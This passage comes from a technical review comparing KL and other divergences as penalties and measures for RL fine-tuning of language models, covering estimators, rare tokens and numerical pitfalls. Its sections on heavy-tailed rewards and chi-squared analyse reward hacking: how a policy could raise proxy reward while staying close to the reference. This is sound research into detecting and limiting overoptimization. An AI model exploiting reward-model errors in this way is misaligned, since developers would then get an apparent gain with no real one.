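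*EMA Policy Gradient* also favours the forward direction, on a different task. It trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions with a search engine, using its moving-average reference. Average accuracy was 42.3% with a forward penalty and 36.4% with a reverse one. However, adding a term that shifts probability away from the most likely tokens raised the reverse version to 42.5% and barely changed the forward version. The forward penalty therefore seems to have helped by keeping the policy's choices varied, which a developer can achieve in other ways.

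*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) used an adjusted copy of the current policy as the reference, and forward KL again did better than reverse KL. The paper explains that forward KL penalizes the policy only for discarding tokens that are plausible under the reference, while reverse KL forces it to imitate more closely a reference that was not meant to be an ideal policy.

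Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on mathematics in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each penalty and counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct. With the same type of estimator, the reverse penalty scored higher on five of six benchmarks, including MATH500 (84.8% against 75.6%). The forward penalty scored higher on AIME 2025 (18.9% against 11.8%). They suggest that forward KL kept the policy more random than mathematics requires. Developers can avoid the choice by dropping the penalty, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several projects that did better without it.

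Researchers often explain these differences by calling forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking". The terms come from fitting a limited model to a fixed distribution, where forward KL makes the model cover everything the distribution does and reverse KL lets it settle on one part. The terms are less helpful for a penalty, because the reward also shapes the result. With the right-or-wrong reward above, the best policy under either penalty keeps the reference's relative odds among correct answers, so neither favours a single solution in principle. Differences in practice must come from how training approaches the optimum, or from limits on what the network can represent.

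Neither direction guarantees variety when some solutions receive more reward than others. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that a fixed KL penalty can't stop a policy from concentrating on one strategy if that strategy's reward advantage is large enough relative to the penalty coefficient β. For example, if the reference uses the better of two strategies 10% of the time and that strategy's reward advantage is 10β, the best policy under a reverse-KL penalty uses it more than 99.9% of the time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty counteracts but doesn't remove.

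### Why a good penalty can be a poor measure

A penalty influences training through its gradient, the direction in which it pushes the model's parameters. A measure matters only for its value. The two can separate even within one line of code. GRPO, a common RL method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, estimates KL from the single token that the policy sampled at each position. *EMA Policy Gradient* compares three such estimators. With w as the reference's probability for the sampled token divided by the trained policy's, they behave as follows when placed directly in the training loss:

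| Estimator | Formula | Average value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −log w | reverse KL | zero |
| K2 | (log w)² / 2 | not a KL | gradient of reverse KL |
| K3 | w − 1 − log w | reverse KL | gradient of forward KL |

GRPO uses K3. The average of w over the policy's own tokens is 1, so the extra w − 1 cancels out of K3's average value, which leaves reverse KL. It doesn't cancel out of the gradient, because the code differentiates each sampled term as though the sampling probabilities were fixed. A GRPO run can therefore log reverse KL while training against forward KL. K1 is a good measure of reverse KL but has no average effect as a penalty. K2 works as a penalty, although it is a biased measure of reverse KL.

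A penalty can also work better when it represents the full divergence less faithfully. Each token affects the context for every later one, so the gradient of the KL over whole responses includes each token's effect on later divergence. GRPO's token-level penalty leaves that effect out. When Yao and colleagues restored it, the share of AIME 2024 problems that a 30-billion-parameter model solved within 16 attempts rose from 51% to 64%. But *EMA Policy Gradient* found that a method with a whole-response penalty scored 10.6% on the search task, compared with 31.2% for ordinary GRPO. The paper's explanation is that penalizing each token for everything that follows doesn't help over long reasoning traces. These results are about training and don't change which divergence describes the finished model more accurately.

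The retention experiment has a similar complication, because its forward penalty trains the model on responses that the reference wrote, which amounts to rehearsing old material. A version that only rehearsed the reference's correct answers preserved about as much mathematical ability as the full forward penalty at all three sizes. The benefit may therefore come from the rehearsal, so the experiment doesn't by itself show that a lower forward KL means less forgetting.

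Even when developers adjust β to hold reverse KL near a target, runs that end at the same reverse KL can differ widely in forward KL, as the two-answer example shows. To measure the displacement, a researcher should sample fresh responses from both finished models on the same prompts and compute KL in both directions, regardless of which direction the training penalized.

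## Divergences other than KL

The logarithm in KL shrinks large ratios between two models' probabilities. If the trained policy makes a response a million times as likely as the reference does, the log-ratio is only 13.8. Other divergences apply a different function to the same ratio. Some are far more sensitive to large ratios, while others limit how much any one response can contribute.

### f-divergences and the Rényi family

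Write ρ(y) for trained(y) / reference(y), the ratio for a response y. An f-divergence takes a convex function f that equals zero at 1 and averages it over text from the reference:

D_f(trained || reference) = Σ reference(y) · f(ρ(y))

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, list the common choices. In this table the trained policy comes first, except in forward KL:

| Divergence | f(ρ) | Value when all ratios are near 1 | Largest possible value |
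|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | ρ log ρ | half of chi-squared | infinite |
| Forward KL | −log ρ | half of chi-squared | infinite |
| Chi-squared | (ρ − 1)² | chi-squared | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ [ρ log ρ − (ρ + 1) log((ρ + 1)/2)] | one-eighth of chi-squared | ln 2 |
| Total variation | ½ \|ρ − 1\| | not proportional to chi-squared | 1 |

Scales vary between papers. Wu and colleagues use a Jensen–Shannon divergence twice as large as this one, for example.

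The third column comes from expanding f around ρ = 1, where f(ρ) is roughly f′(1) · (ρ − 1) + ½ f″(1) · (ρ − 1)². The first term averages to zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one. The second averages to ½ f″(1) times chi-squared, so for small changes all smooth f-divergences are the same up to a constant factor. If a reference gives two answers 50% probability each and training moves them to 51% and 49%, chi-squared is 0.0004, KL is 0.0002 in both directions and Jensen–Shannon is 0.00005. Moving to 52% and 48% quadruples all of them. Total variation only doubles, from 0.01 to 0.02, because its function has a kink at 1.

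For small, evenly spread changes, smooth divergences differ only by roughly constant factors, so choosing between them is like choosing a unit. The choice matters when training has moved the model a long way, or has concentrated a small movement on a few responses. For example, if a behaviour goes from one in a million responses to one in a thousand, the overall distribution barely changes, but the behaviour's probability rises by a factor of 1,000. Chi-squared is then about 170 times reverse KL, compared with about twice for small, evenly spread changes.

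The Rényi divergences form a second family, with an adjustable order α:

D_α(trained || reference) = 1/(α − 1) · log E_trained[ρ^(α − 1)]

Rényi divergence gives large probability ratios more weight at higher orders, so its value never falls as the order α rises. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the main special cases. The divergence approaches reverse KL as α approaches 1, equals log(1 + chi-squared) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio for any response as α goes to infinity.

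Comparing Rényi divergences of different orders shows how evenly training changed response probabilities. If training only removes some of the reference model's responses and renormalizes the rest, every remaining response has the same ratio of trained to reference probability, and all orders give the same value. A wide gap between orders means that a few responses have log-ratios far above the average.

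### Heavy-tailed reward errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* makes the best-known argument against relying on KL. It treats the proxy reward as the sum of true utility and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL(trained || reference) arbitrarily close to zero, but no more utility than the reference.

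The proof constructs such a policy by taking all the responses whose proxy reward exceeds some high threshold t and raising their combined probability to c/t, without changing their relative odds. Each of these responses has a reward above t, so the average reward rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence from the reference is at most about (c/t) · log(1/tail), where "tail" is the probability that the reference gave to those responses. When the proxy reward has a heavy tail, log(1/tail) grows more slowly than t, so raising the threshold brings the KL divergence towards zero for any chosen c.

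Suppose a response from the reference model has a reward above t with probability 1/t³, so one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that raises the probability of those responses to 1% increases the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence from the reference of 0.15 nats. A policy that instead raises the probability of scoring above one million from one in 10¹⁸ to one in 100,000 also increases the average reward by about 15, but its KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. This second policy behaves like the reference 99.999% of the time, so its average utility is almost unchanged, provided that utility, unlike reward, has no heavy tail.

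This cannot happen when the tails are light, because a limit on KL then also limits the average gain in proxy reward, and the gain shrinks to zero as KL does. If the error is also independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise average utility without limit.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* measured two open reward models in 2024 to find out which case applies, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores on 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed, and so light-tailed, as were the Pythia model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because of one outlier, though another test was consistent with light tails.

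Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and raise average reward by only about 0.02. Filtering Llama's ordinary responses would raise average reward far more at the same KL.

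These reward models are small and old, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences. Zhang and colleagues also report that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and they had to create heavy tails artificially for one of their experiments. A reward of +1 or −1 for a final answer has no tail. The theorem therefore shows a real weakness in KL, but it probably doesn't explain most observed reward hacking. *Catastrophic Goodhart* attributes overoptimization with light-tailed rewards to errors that depend on utility, as when the responses that fool a reward model are also bad.

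The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. A stricter divergence removes only part of the problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if responses are filtered to keep those above a proxy reward threshold, and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than utility's, average utility falls back to its starting level as the threshold rises. Every Rényi order gives the same value for a filtered policy, so none would give an earlier warning than KL.

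### Chi-squared and the reward model's accuracy

Chi-squared reacts very differently to the two policies in the example. Between the first and the second, KL falls from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats, while chi-squared rises from about 100,000 to 100 million. The reason is a standard inequality, which holds for any quantity with a finite standard deviation under the reference:

change in average ≤ (standard deviation under the reference) · √chi-squared(trained || reference)

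The rewards in the example have a standard deviation of about 0.87, so no policy can gain 15 unless its chi-squared divergence is at least 300. KL gives no equivalent guarantee without an assumption about the reward's tails.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to errors in the reward model. A developer trains the reward model on responses from the reference, so its typical error on them is small. On the trained policy's responses, the average error is at most √(1 + chi-squared) times the root-mean-square error on the reference's. If the root-mean-square error is 0.1 and chi-squared is 8, the average error is at most 0.3. A developer worried about reward hacking can therefore use chi-squared to judge how far the reward model's accuracy carries over to the trained policy.

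The training method χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing log ρ with ρ + log ρ, which amounts to penalizing chi-squared and KL together. The KL term is needed because chi-squared alone can push a response's probability to exactly zero, which breaks the derivation behind DPO. If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under the combined penalty raises a response's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β, compared with up to exp(R/β) under KL alone. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, those limits are 11 and about 22,000.

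In one of their examples, the reference model gives a safe response (value 0.5) half of the time, a rare excellent response (value 1) and a rare bad response (value 0) 5% of the time each, and other worthless responses 40% of the time. The feedback data contains neither rare response, and the reward model confuses the two. With β at 0.1, a KL penalty produces a policy that gives the bad response 94% of the time and has an average true value of 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the reference. The combined penalty gives the bad response 26% of the time and raises the average to 0.36.

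Part of that gap arises because the combined penalty is stronger at the same β. Raising β to 0.6 lets KL alone reach about 0.34. But Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which no value of β makes DPO work well.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's true reward falls short of any other policy's by an amount at most proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of preference pairs and C is one plus the other policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. Given enough preference pairs, χPO therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the reference covers well, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy it could have learned. The χPO guarantee assumes a particular model of human preferences and a well-chosen β, and the constant of proportionality grows exponentially with the range of rewards. They also prove that no method can offer this kind of guarantee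 if people's preferences may be circular.

They tested χPO on summarization with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged how often each method's summaries beat a baseline:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
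| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The methods perform about equally with the usual settings (first row). χPO does better when the penalty is weak or training goes on too long.

Another group, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), later found a similar pattern when they trained Llama-3.2-3B with several methods in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. On summarization with a weak penalty, χPO was the only earlier method that avoided overoptimization. On general instructions with a standard penalty, χPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 (6.85% against 5.81%) but did worse on MT-Bench (5.09 against 5.39) and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (67.2% against 71.1%).

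More recently, Zhang and colleagues proved that limiting any Rényi divergence with α above 1 also limits the gain in proxy reward, even for some heavy-tailed rewards, though their theorem doesn't cover tails as heavy as 1/t³. In training runs, higher-order penalties kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than KL did, both when the rewards were artificially heavy-tailed and when the policy could exploit particular tokens that the reward model overrated.

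Chi-squared is hard to estimate from samples because it averages the probability ratio itself rather than its logarithm, so a few extreme responses can supply most of the total. Suppose the log-ratios of the trained policy's responses follow a normal distribution with a mean of 12.5 nats and a standard deviation of 5. A few hundred samples give a good estimate of reverse KL. But 1 + chi-squared is e²⁵, or about 72 billion, and half of it comes from responses that together turn up about once in 3.5 million samples. An estimate from 1,000 responses would almost certainly be far too low.

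### Visited states instead of actions

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also favour chi-squared, but they argue that the usual penalty is wrong to compare two policies' distributions of actions in each situation. They instead compare the policies' occupancy measures, which are how often each policy ends up in each situation.

In one example, a simulated controller gives insulin to diabetic patients, and its proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained controller gives slightly less insulin than the reference controller at each step, so its actions look normal, but the shortfall accumulates until the patients' glucose levels are far outside the healthy range. The divergence between the states the two controllers visit therefore becomes large even though the divergence between their actions stays small.

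They define a proxy as a reward whose correlation with the true reward, r, is positive in the situations that the reference visits. They then prove a lower bound, with each gain in standard deviations under the reference:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · chi-squared)]

Here chi-squared compares the states and actions that the trained policy visits with those that the reference visits. Suppose the proxy reward has a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward and rises by 2 standard deviations. If chi-squared is 9, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.25 standard deviations. If chi-squared is 16, the true reward might have fallen.

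The experiments used five environments. The table gives the median true reward for the best penalty strength, and higher is better:

| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, visited states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
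| Chi-squared, visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |

Most of the improvement in the glucose task came from comparing visited states. Replacing KL with chi-squared made a large difference only in the gridworld, a toy task about watering tomatoes. For the chatbot, the difference between KL and chi-squared was smaller than the variation between runs with the same KL penalty. The evidence for comparing visited states is therefore stronger than the evidence for using chi-squared.

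The chatbot has no results for visited states because, in a single-turn conversation, the policy changes only its own response, so comparing visited states is the same as comparing responses. The two comparisons differ when a model uses tools or talks with someone over many turns, since the environment's reactions also affect which states the model visits. Laidlaw and colleagues expected this to matter for language-model agents, which are now common. Nobody can compute the probability of each visited state directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the two policies' states and used its output to estimate the ratio of their probabilities. Errors in the classifier therefore cause errors in the measurement. *Catastrophic Goodhart* points out that comparing visited states also doesn't fix KL's weakness with heavy tails.

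### The maximum ratio

The strictest Rényi divergence, with infinite α, depends only on the largest factor by which any response's probability rose. If that factor is M, no behaviour can be more than M times as common as it was under the reference.

Best-of-n has a simple limit of this kind. A response can win only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its original probability. Best-of-16 can therefore raise a one-in-a-million event to at most 16 in a million, even if the reward model loves it. Its reverse KL is at most 1.84 nats, and a different policy can spend the same 1.84 nats on the rare event alone:

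| Policy | Reverse KL | Rényi, α = 2 | Log of maximum ratio | A one-in-a-million event becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 2.11 | 2.77 | at most 16 in a million |
| Raises only the rare event | 1.84 | 10.2 | 12.0 | about 16.5% |

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the formulas used for the best-of-16 values. Like the KL formula, these formulas give upper bounds that become exact when the chance of drawing the same response twice is negligible. The two policies are equally far from the reference in KL, but the rare event is about 10,000 times as common under the second.

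With the earlier budget of 2 nats, reverse KL allows a one-in-a-million behaviour to rise to 18%, a Rényi divergence with α = 2 allows 0.25%, and a log maximum ratio allows 7.4 in a million. The maximum ratio is the best of these guarantees for someone mainly concerned about a rare catastrophe. It also prevents the heavy-tailed construction, because the average of any non-negative reward can rise by at most a factor of M.

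For best-of-n, M follows from the procedure, but for a model trained with RL it is hard to determine, because someone would have to find the response with the largest ratio among all possible responses. The largest ratio in a sample gives only a lower bound, since the sample may not include that response. The measure also ignores every other response, so a harmless catchphrase can determine its value.

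With the trained policy as the first argument, both chi-squared and the maximum ratio can stay small even if the model loses existing abilities. For example, a policy that drops responses making up half of the reference's probability and keeps the rest in proportion has a maximum ratio of only 2. As with KL, detecting such losses requires putting the reference first.

### Total variation and Jensen–Shannon

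Bounded measures take the opposite approach. Total variation equals the largest change in the frequency of any behaviour. If it is 0.05, no behaviour has become more or less common by more than five percentage points. The average of any score between 0 and 1 has also changed by at most 0.05. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each model with an even mixture of the two and averages the two KLs:

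JS = ½ KL(trained || mixture) + ½ KL(reference || mixture)

Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence stay finite when one distribution gives a response zero probability, and no single response can dominate either measure. For example, a response that the trained policy gives 1% of the time and the reference never gives adds 0.005 to total variation and about 0.0035 nats to Jensen–Shannon, but makes reverse KL infinite. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon also don't depend on which distribution comes first, which avoids the confusion over "forward" and "reverse".

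Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence both measure how well two models can be told apart from a single response. Suppose the response is equally likely to have come from either model, and someone has to guess which one wrote it. The best possible guesser is right with probability (1 + total variation)/2. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average amount of information the response gives about which model wrote it. This can't exceed ln 2 nats, or one bit.

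When the reference is human behaviour, a researcher can estimate a lower bound on total variation without knowing how likely a person was to write each response. The researcher trains a classifier to separate human responses from the model's and tests it on new examples, half from each. If it is right 80% of the time, total variation is at least about 0.6, allowing for sampling error. Low accuracy doesn't show that total variation is small, because a better classifier might have found a difference.

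The cost of a ceiling is saturation. Once two distributions barely overlap, bounded measures hardly respond to further movement. Mroueh's formulas show this for best-of-n:

| Measure | Best-of-2 | Best-of-16 | Best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Reverse KL | 0.19 | 1.84 | 5.91 |
| Chi-squared | 0.33 | 7.26 | 499 |
| Forward KL | 0.31 | 12.2 | 992 |

Going from 16 draws to 1,000 makes the selection much more severe, but total variation can increase only slightly because it is already close to its maximum of 1. If a policy always repeats a response that had a 1% probability under the reference, its total variation is 0.99 and its reverse KL is 4.6 nats. If the response instead had a probability of one in 10³⁰, total variation rounds to 1.00, while reverse KL is 69 nats. Total variation over whole responses easily gets close to 1 because small differences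 at each token accumulate.

A bounded measure can stay small despite a dangerous change in a rare behaviour. A total variation of 0.001 is compatible with a one-in-a-million action becoming a one-in-a-thousand action.

The ceiling also makes these measures weak penalties against large changes. A Jensen–Shannon penalty is at most β · ln 2, so a policy that gains more reward than that still scores higher than the reference after the penalty, however far it has moved. Wu and colleagues prove that a broad class of divergences, including Jensen–Shannon and both directions of KL, allows efficient learning from online preference feedback. However, they measure progress towards the best policy under each penalty, and that policy may still exploit the reward.

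## How rare tokens affect the measurement

A single token can largely determine the measured distance between two language models if one model uses it fairly often and the other almost never does. Suppose that at some point in a response the trained policy gives a token a probability of 0.10, and the reference gives it 0.0001. The trained policy makes room by scaling down all its other tokens evenly. The second column changes only the reference's probability for that token:

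| Measure | Reference gives the token 0.0001 | Reference gives the token 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, KL(trained \|\| reference) | 0.60 | 1.52 |
| Chi-squared (trained first) | about 100 | about 1,000,000 |
| Forward KL, KL(reference \|\| trained) | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.036 | 0.036 |

Reverse KL weights the token's log-ratio by 0.10, so each tenfold drop in the reference's probability adds 0.1 · ln 10, or 0.23 nats. Chi-squared grows tenfold with each such drop. Forward KL weights the token by the reference's own probability, which is tiny in both columns, so nearly all of the 0.105 nats comes from the other tokens, whose probabilities are scaled down.

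The two references would behave almost identically, since neither produces the token more than once in 10,000 attempts on average. But reverse KL is two and a half times as large in the second column, even though the trained policy is the same in both. Forward KL has the same weakness for tokens that training has nearly eliminated. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.10, lowering the trained policy's probability from 0.0001 to 0.00000001 raises forward KL from 0.60 to 1.52 nats, while reverse KL stays near 0.105.

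### Why the smallest probabilities are unreliable

Reverse KL therefore depends on the reference's tail, the many tokens it gives very low probabilities. Training data contains little information about these tokens. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) analyses the simplest case, estimating each token's probability by counting. The expected KL(true || estimated) is infinite for any finite sample, because there is always some chance that the sample is missing a possible token. Once every possible token has appeared, the expected KL is proportional to the number of possible tokens divided by the sample size.

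A neural network gives every token some probability, which keeps the divergence finite. But if a token never followed a given context in training, its probability there depends on how the network generalizes and how developers trained it.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, can greatly affect the probabilities a model gives rare tokens. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, shows that Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, tends to give rare tokens probabilities below their frequency in the data. Each training step without the token pushes its score down slightly, and each step with the token pushes it up strongly. Plain gradient descent adds these pushes together, and they balance when the token's probability matches its frequency. Adam divides each push by a running average of recent gradient sizes. That average peaks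 just after the token appears and then falls, so Adam shrinks the upward push and enlarges the later downward ones.

Kar derives an exact result for RMSProp, a version of Adam without momentum, when a token appears at regular intervals. The ratio of the token's final probability to its true frequency approaches

κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1))

where κ is the number of steps between appearances divided by the number of steps that the running average effectively covers. The ratio is 77% at κ = 1 and 3.4% at κ = 10. If a reference underestimates the token in the example by that last factor, reverse KL rises by 0.34 nats. When tokens appeared at random intervals, the bias at large κ was even greater than the formula predicts.

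Kar also trained small language models whose vocabulary included 2,048 tokens that never appeared in the data. The average log-probability of these tokens was −13.5 after training by gradient descent with momentum and −27.4 after training with one setting of Adam. If later training made the model use such a token 10% of the time, the choice between those optimizers alone would change reverse KL by about 1.4 nats. Reserved chat markers are often missing from the training data in the same way.

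Kar tested only small synthetic problems, so the size of the effect in large models is unknown. With millions of tokens in each pretraining batch, only extremely rare tokens have a κ above 1. Fine-tuning with small batches pushes κ above 1 for many more tokens, so an SFT reference could be less reliable on rare tokens than the base model it was trained from.

### Truncation, precision and tokenizers

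Developers often sample with top-p truncation. At each position, the software keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, sets the rest to zero and rescales. With p at 0.7, two models can end up keeping different tokens:

| Token | Reference | Trained | Reference, truncated | Trained, truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.625 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.375 | 0 |
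| C | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Before truncation, reverse KL is 0.26 nats and forward KL is 0.21. After truncation, both are infinite, because each model can produce a token that the other cannot. Software may report an error or an arbitrary large number instead. Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite, but truncation raises it from 0.057 to 0.35 nats.

Truncation can also hide a change. If both models give the same token more than 70%, both truncated distributions contain only that token, and every divergence between them is zero. This is true even if training raised that token's probability from 0.71 to 0.99, which is a reverse KL of about 0.30 nats on the full distributions. Researchers should therefore state whether a figure describes the full distributions or the truncated ones that users sample from.

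Numerical precision creates another error. Developers commonly train in BF16, a 16-bit number format that stores 7 bits of a number's fraction, while the alternative, FP16, stores 10. Reinforcement learning often uses one program to generate text and another to train on it, and the two can compute different probabilities even when they run the same model. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) attributes much of this disagreement to BF16's coarse rounding. On Qwen3-4B, *Relax* (2026) measured an absolute difference in log-probability of 0.0122 with BF16 and 0.0016 with FP16. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an average, but they can still distort a small KL. Scoring both models with the same software removes this source of error.

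Rounding errors are larger for rare tokens because their log-probabilities are large negative numbers, and the gaps between representable numbers grow with size. The log of 0.00000001 is about −18.4. BF16 numbers of that size are 0.125 apart, so rounding can shift the value by up to about 0.06. For a token with probability 0.99, whose log-probability is about −0.01, the gap is only 0.00006. FP16 has finer steps but a narrower range. Its smallest positive number is about 0.00000006, so code that stored the probability itself in FP16 would round 0.00000001 to zero and make reverse KL infinite. Storing log-probabilities avoids this.

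Differing tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, raise a more basic problem. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) defines KL only for models that share one set of symbols. If the trained policy's tokenizer keeps "unhappy" as one token and the reference's splits it into "un" and "happy", the reference has no probability for the single token. Giving missing tokens a small made-up probability doesn't help much, because that number then determines the result. In the opening example, each tenfold change in that number changes the result by 0.23 nats.

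A researcher can instead compare the probabilities the two models give to the same text, with each model using its own tokenizer. This is only approximate, because a model can usually produce the same text through several different token sequences. Counting only the standard sequence underestimates the text's probability under both models. The underestimate for the reference raises the measured reverse KL, while the underestimate for the trained policy lowers it. Models in the same family usually share a tokenizer, but their tokenizers will also differ if a developer adds new tokens during fine-tuning.

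### Estimating KL from sampled tokens

The sampled estimators K1 (−log w) and K3 (w − 1 − log w), where w is the reference's probability for a sampled token divided by the trained policy's, both average to reverse KL. Individual readings can be far from that average. The next table gives their standard deviations for a single token in two cases, the opening example and its mirror image:

| | Training raises a token from 0.0001 to 0.10 | Training lowers a token from 0.10 to 0.0001 |
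|---|---|---|
| True reverse KL | 0.60 | 0.105 |
| Standard deviation of K1 | 2.10 | 0.07 |
| Standard deviation of K3 | 1.77 | 9.92 |

In the first case, K3 is slightly more precise than K1 and is never negative, whereas K1 is negative 90% of the time. In the second case, K3 is very unreliable because about 95% of its average comes from the abandoned token, which the policy produces once in 10,000 draws and for which K3 is 992. A sample of 1,000 draws has a 90% chance of missing that token, and K3 would then average about 0.005 nats when the true value is 0.105.

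This helps explain why published tests of K3 disagree. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) found K3 more accurate than K1 in a simulation with few possible outcomes, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that practitioners often prefer K3 for its lower variance. Tang and Munos also tested K2, half the squared log-ratio, which did better than K1 with few samples, but its bias made it worse with many. In the opening example, K2 averages 2.39 nats, four times the true value.

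Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on a GPT-2 model that they had trained with direct preference optimization to write positive film reviews, using 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, K1 gave a KL(trained || reference) of 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while K3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The extreme K3 values often came from negative reviews, which the original model wrote readily and the trained one almost never wrote. K3 should be unbiased in theory, and they attribute its low average to numerical instability in computing w. Yao and colleagues point out that K3 is unbiased only if the tokens come from the current policy. During training, the tokens may come from a slightly older copy of the model.

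A better estimator uses the probabilities that both models already compute for the whole vocabulary at each position in a sampled response. A researcher can calculate the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at each position and add up the results. Amini and colleagues call this the Rao-Blackwellized estimator, after a standard statistical method of replacing a random quantity with its average. For a single token, as in both columns of the table, its standard deviation is zero. Over whole responses, it still varies with which response the policy samples. On the film reviews, it gave the same 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11, and its variance was about half that of K1. It is also never negative and takes little extra computation.

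Amini and colleagues presented a proof that this estimator never has higher variance than K1, but Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* that this is not true in general. A filtered reference is a simple counterexample. Suppose the reference starts with A a quarter of the time and with B otherwise, and follows B with C a third of the time. Filtering it to the responses "A" and "B C" doubles the probability of each, so K1, summed over the response, is always ln 2. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator gives 0.14 nats for "A" and 1.24 for "B C", so it has the same mean but a higher variance.

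Cases where K1 has lower variance than the Rao-Blackwellized estimator seem to be uncommon. In Re and colleagues' tests on responses of up to 256 tokens, the Rao-Blackwellized estimator's variance was 86% of K1's for GPT-2 film reviews, 77% for Tülu 3 and 32% for Gemma 2. When they compared successive versions of a Gemma model, which were much closer together, the figure was 6% to 11%. K1 had lower variance on 1.5% of the 4,096 prompts overall, but on 12.3% of the Tülu 3 prompts. Combining the two estimators with a fitted weight removed most of the disadvantage on those prompts.

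Storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary can take a lot of memory. *EMA Policy Gradient* describes a compromise that computes the exact contribution of the k most likely tokens and draws one more token at random to represent the rest. The k tokens are the most likely ones under the distribution that the KL averages over. For reverse KL, that distribution is the trained policy, so the exact part usually includes a token with probability 0.10 under the policy, however rare it is under the reference.

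None of these estimators can measure what happens on paths the policy didn't sample. For a particular rare phrase, such as a forbidden command, it is better to estimate the probability directly. Re and colleagues did this for thousands of phrases by calculating, at each point in 4,000 GPT-2 samples, how likely the model was to write the phrase next. The relative standard error was 20% or less for 79.7% of phrases, compared with 11.4% of phrases when they counted occurrences.

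### Where reinforcement learning changes the probabilities

The opening example concerns one position in a response. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team from Alibaba and three universities, measured how common large changes are across all positions. It mainly compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One used DAPO, which has no KL penalty and loosens the limit on how much an update can raise a token's probability. The other, from the SimpleRL project, was more tightly constrained. The paper also tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen3-8B-Base and Mistral-Small-24B.

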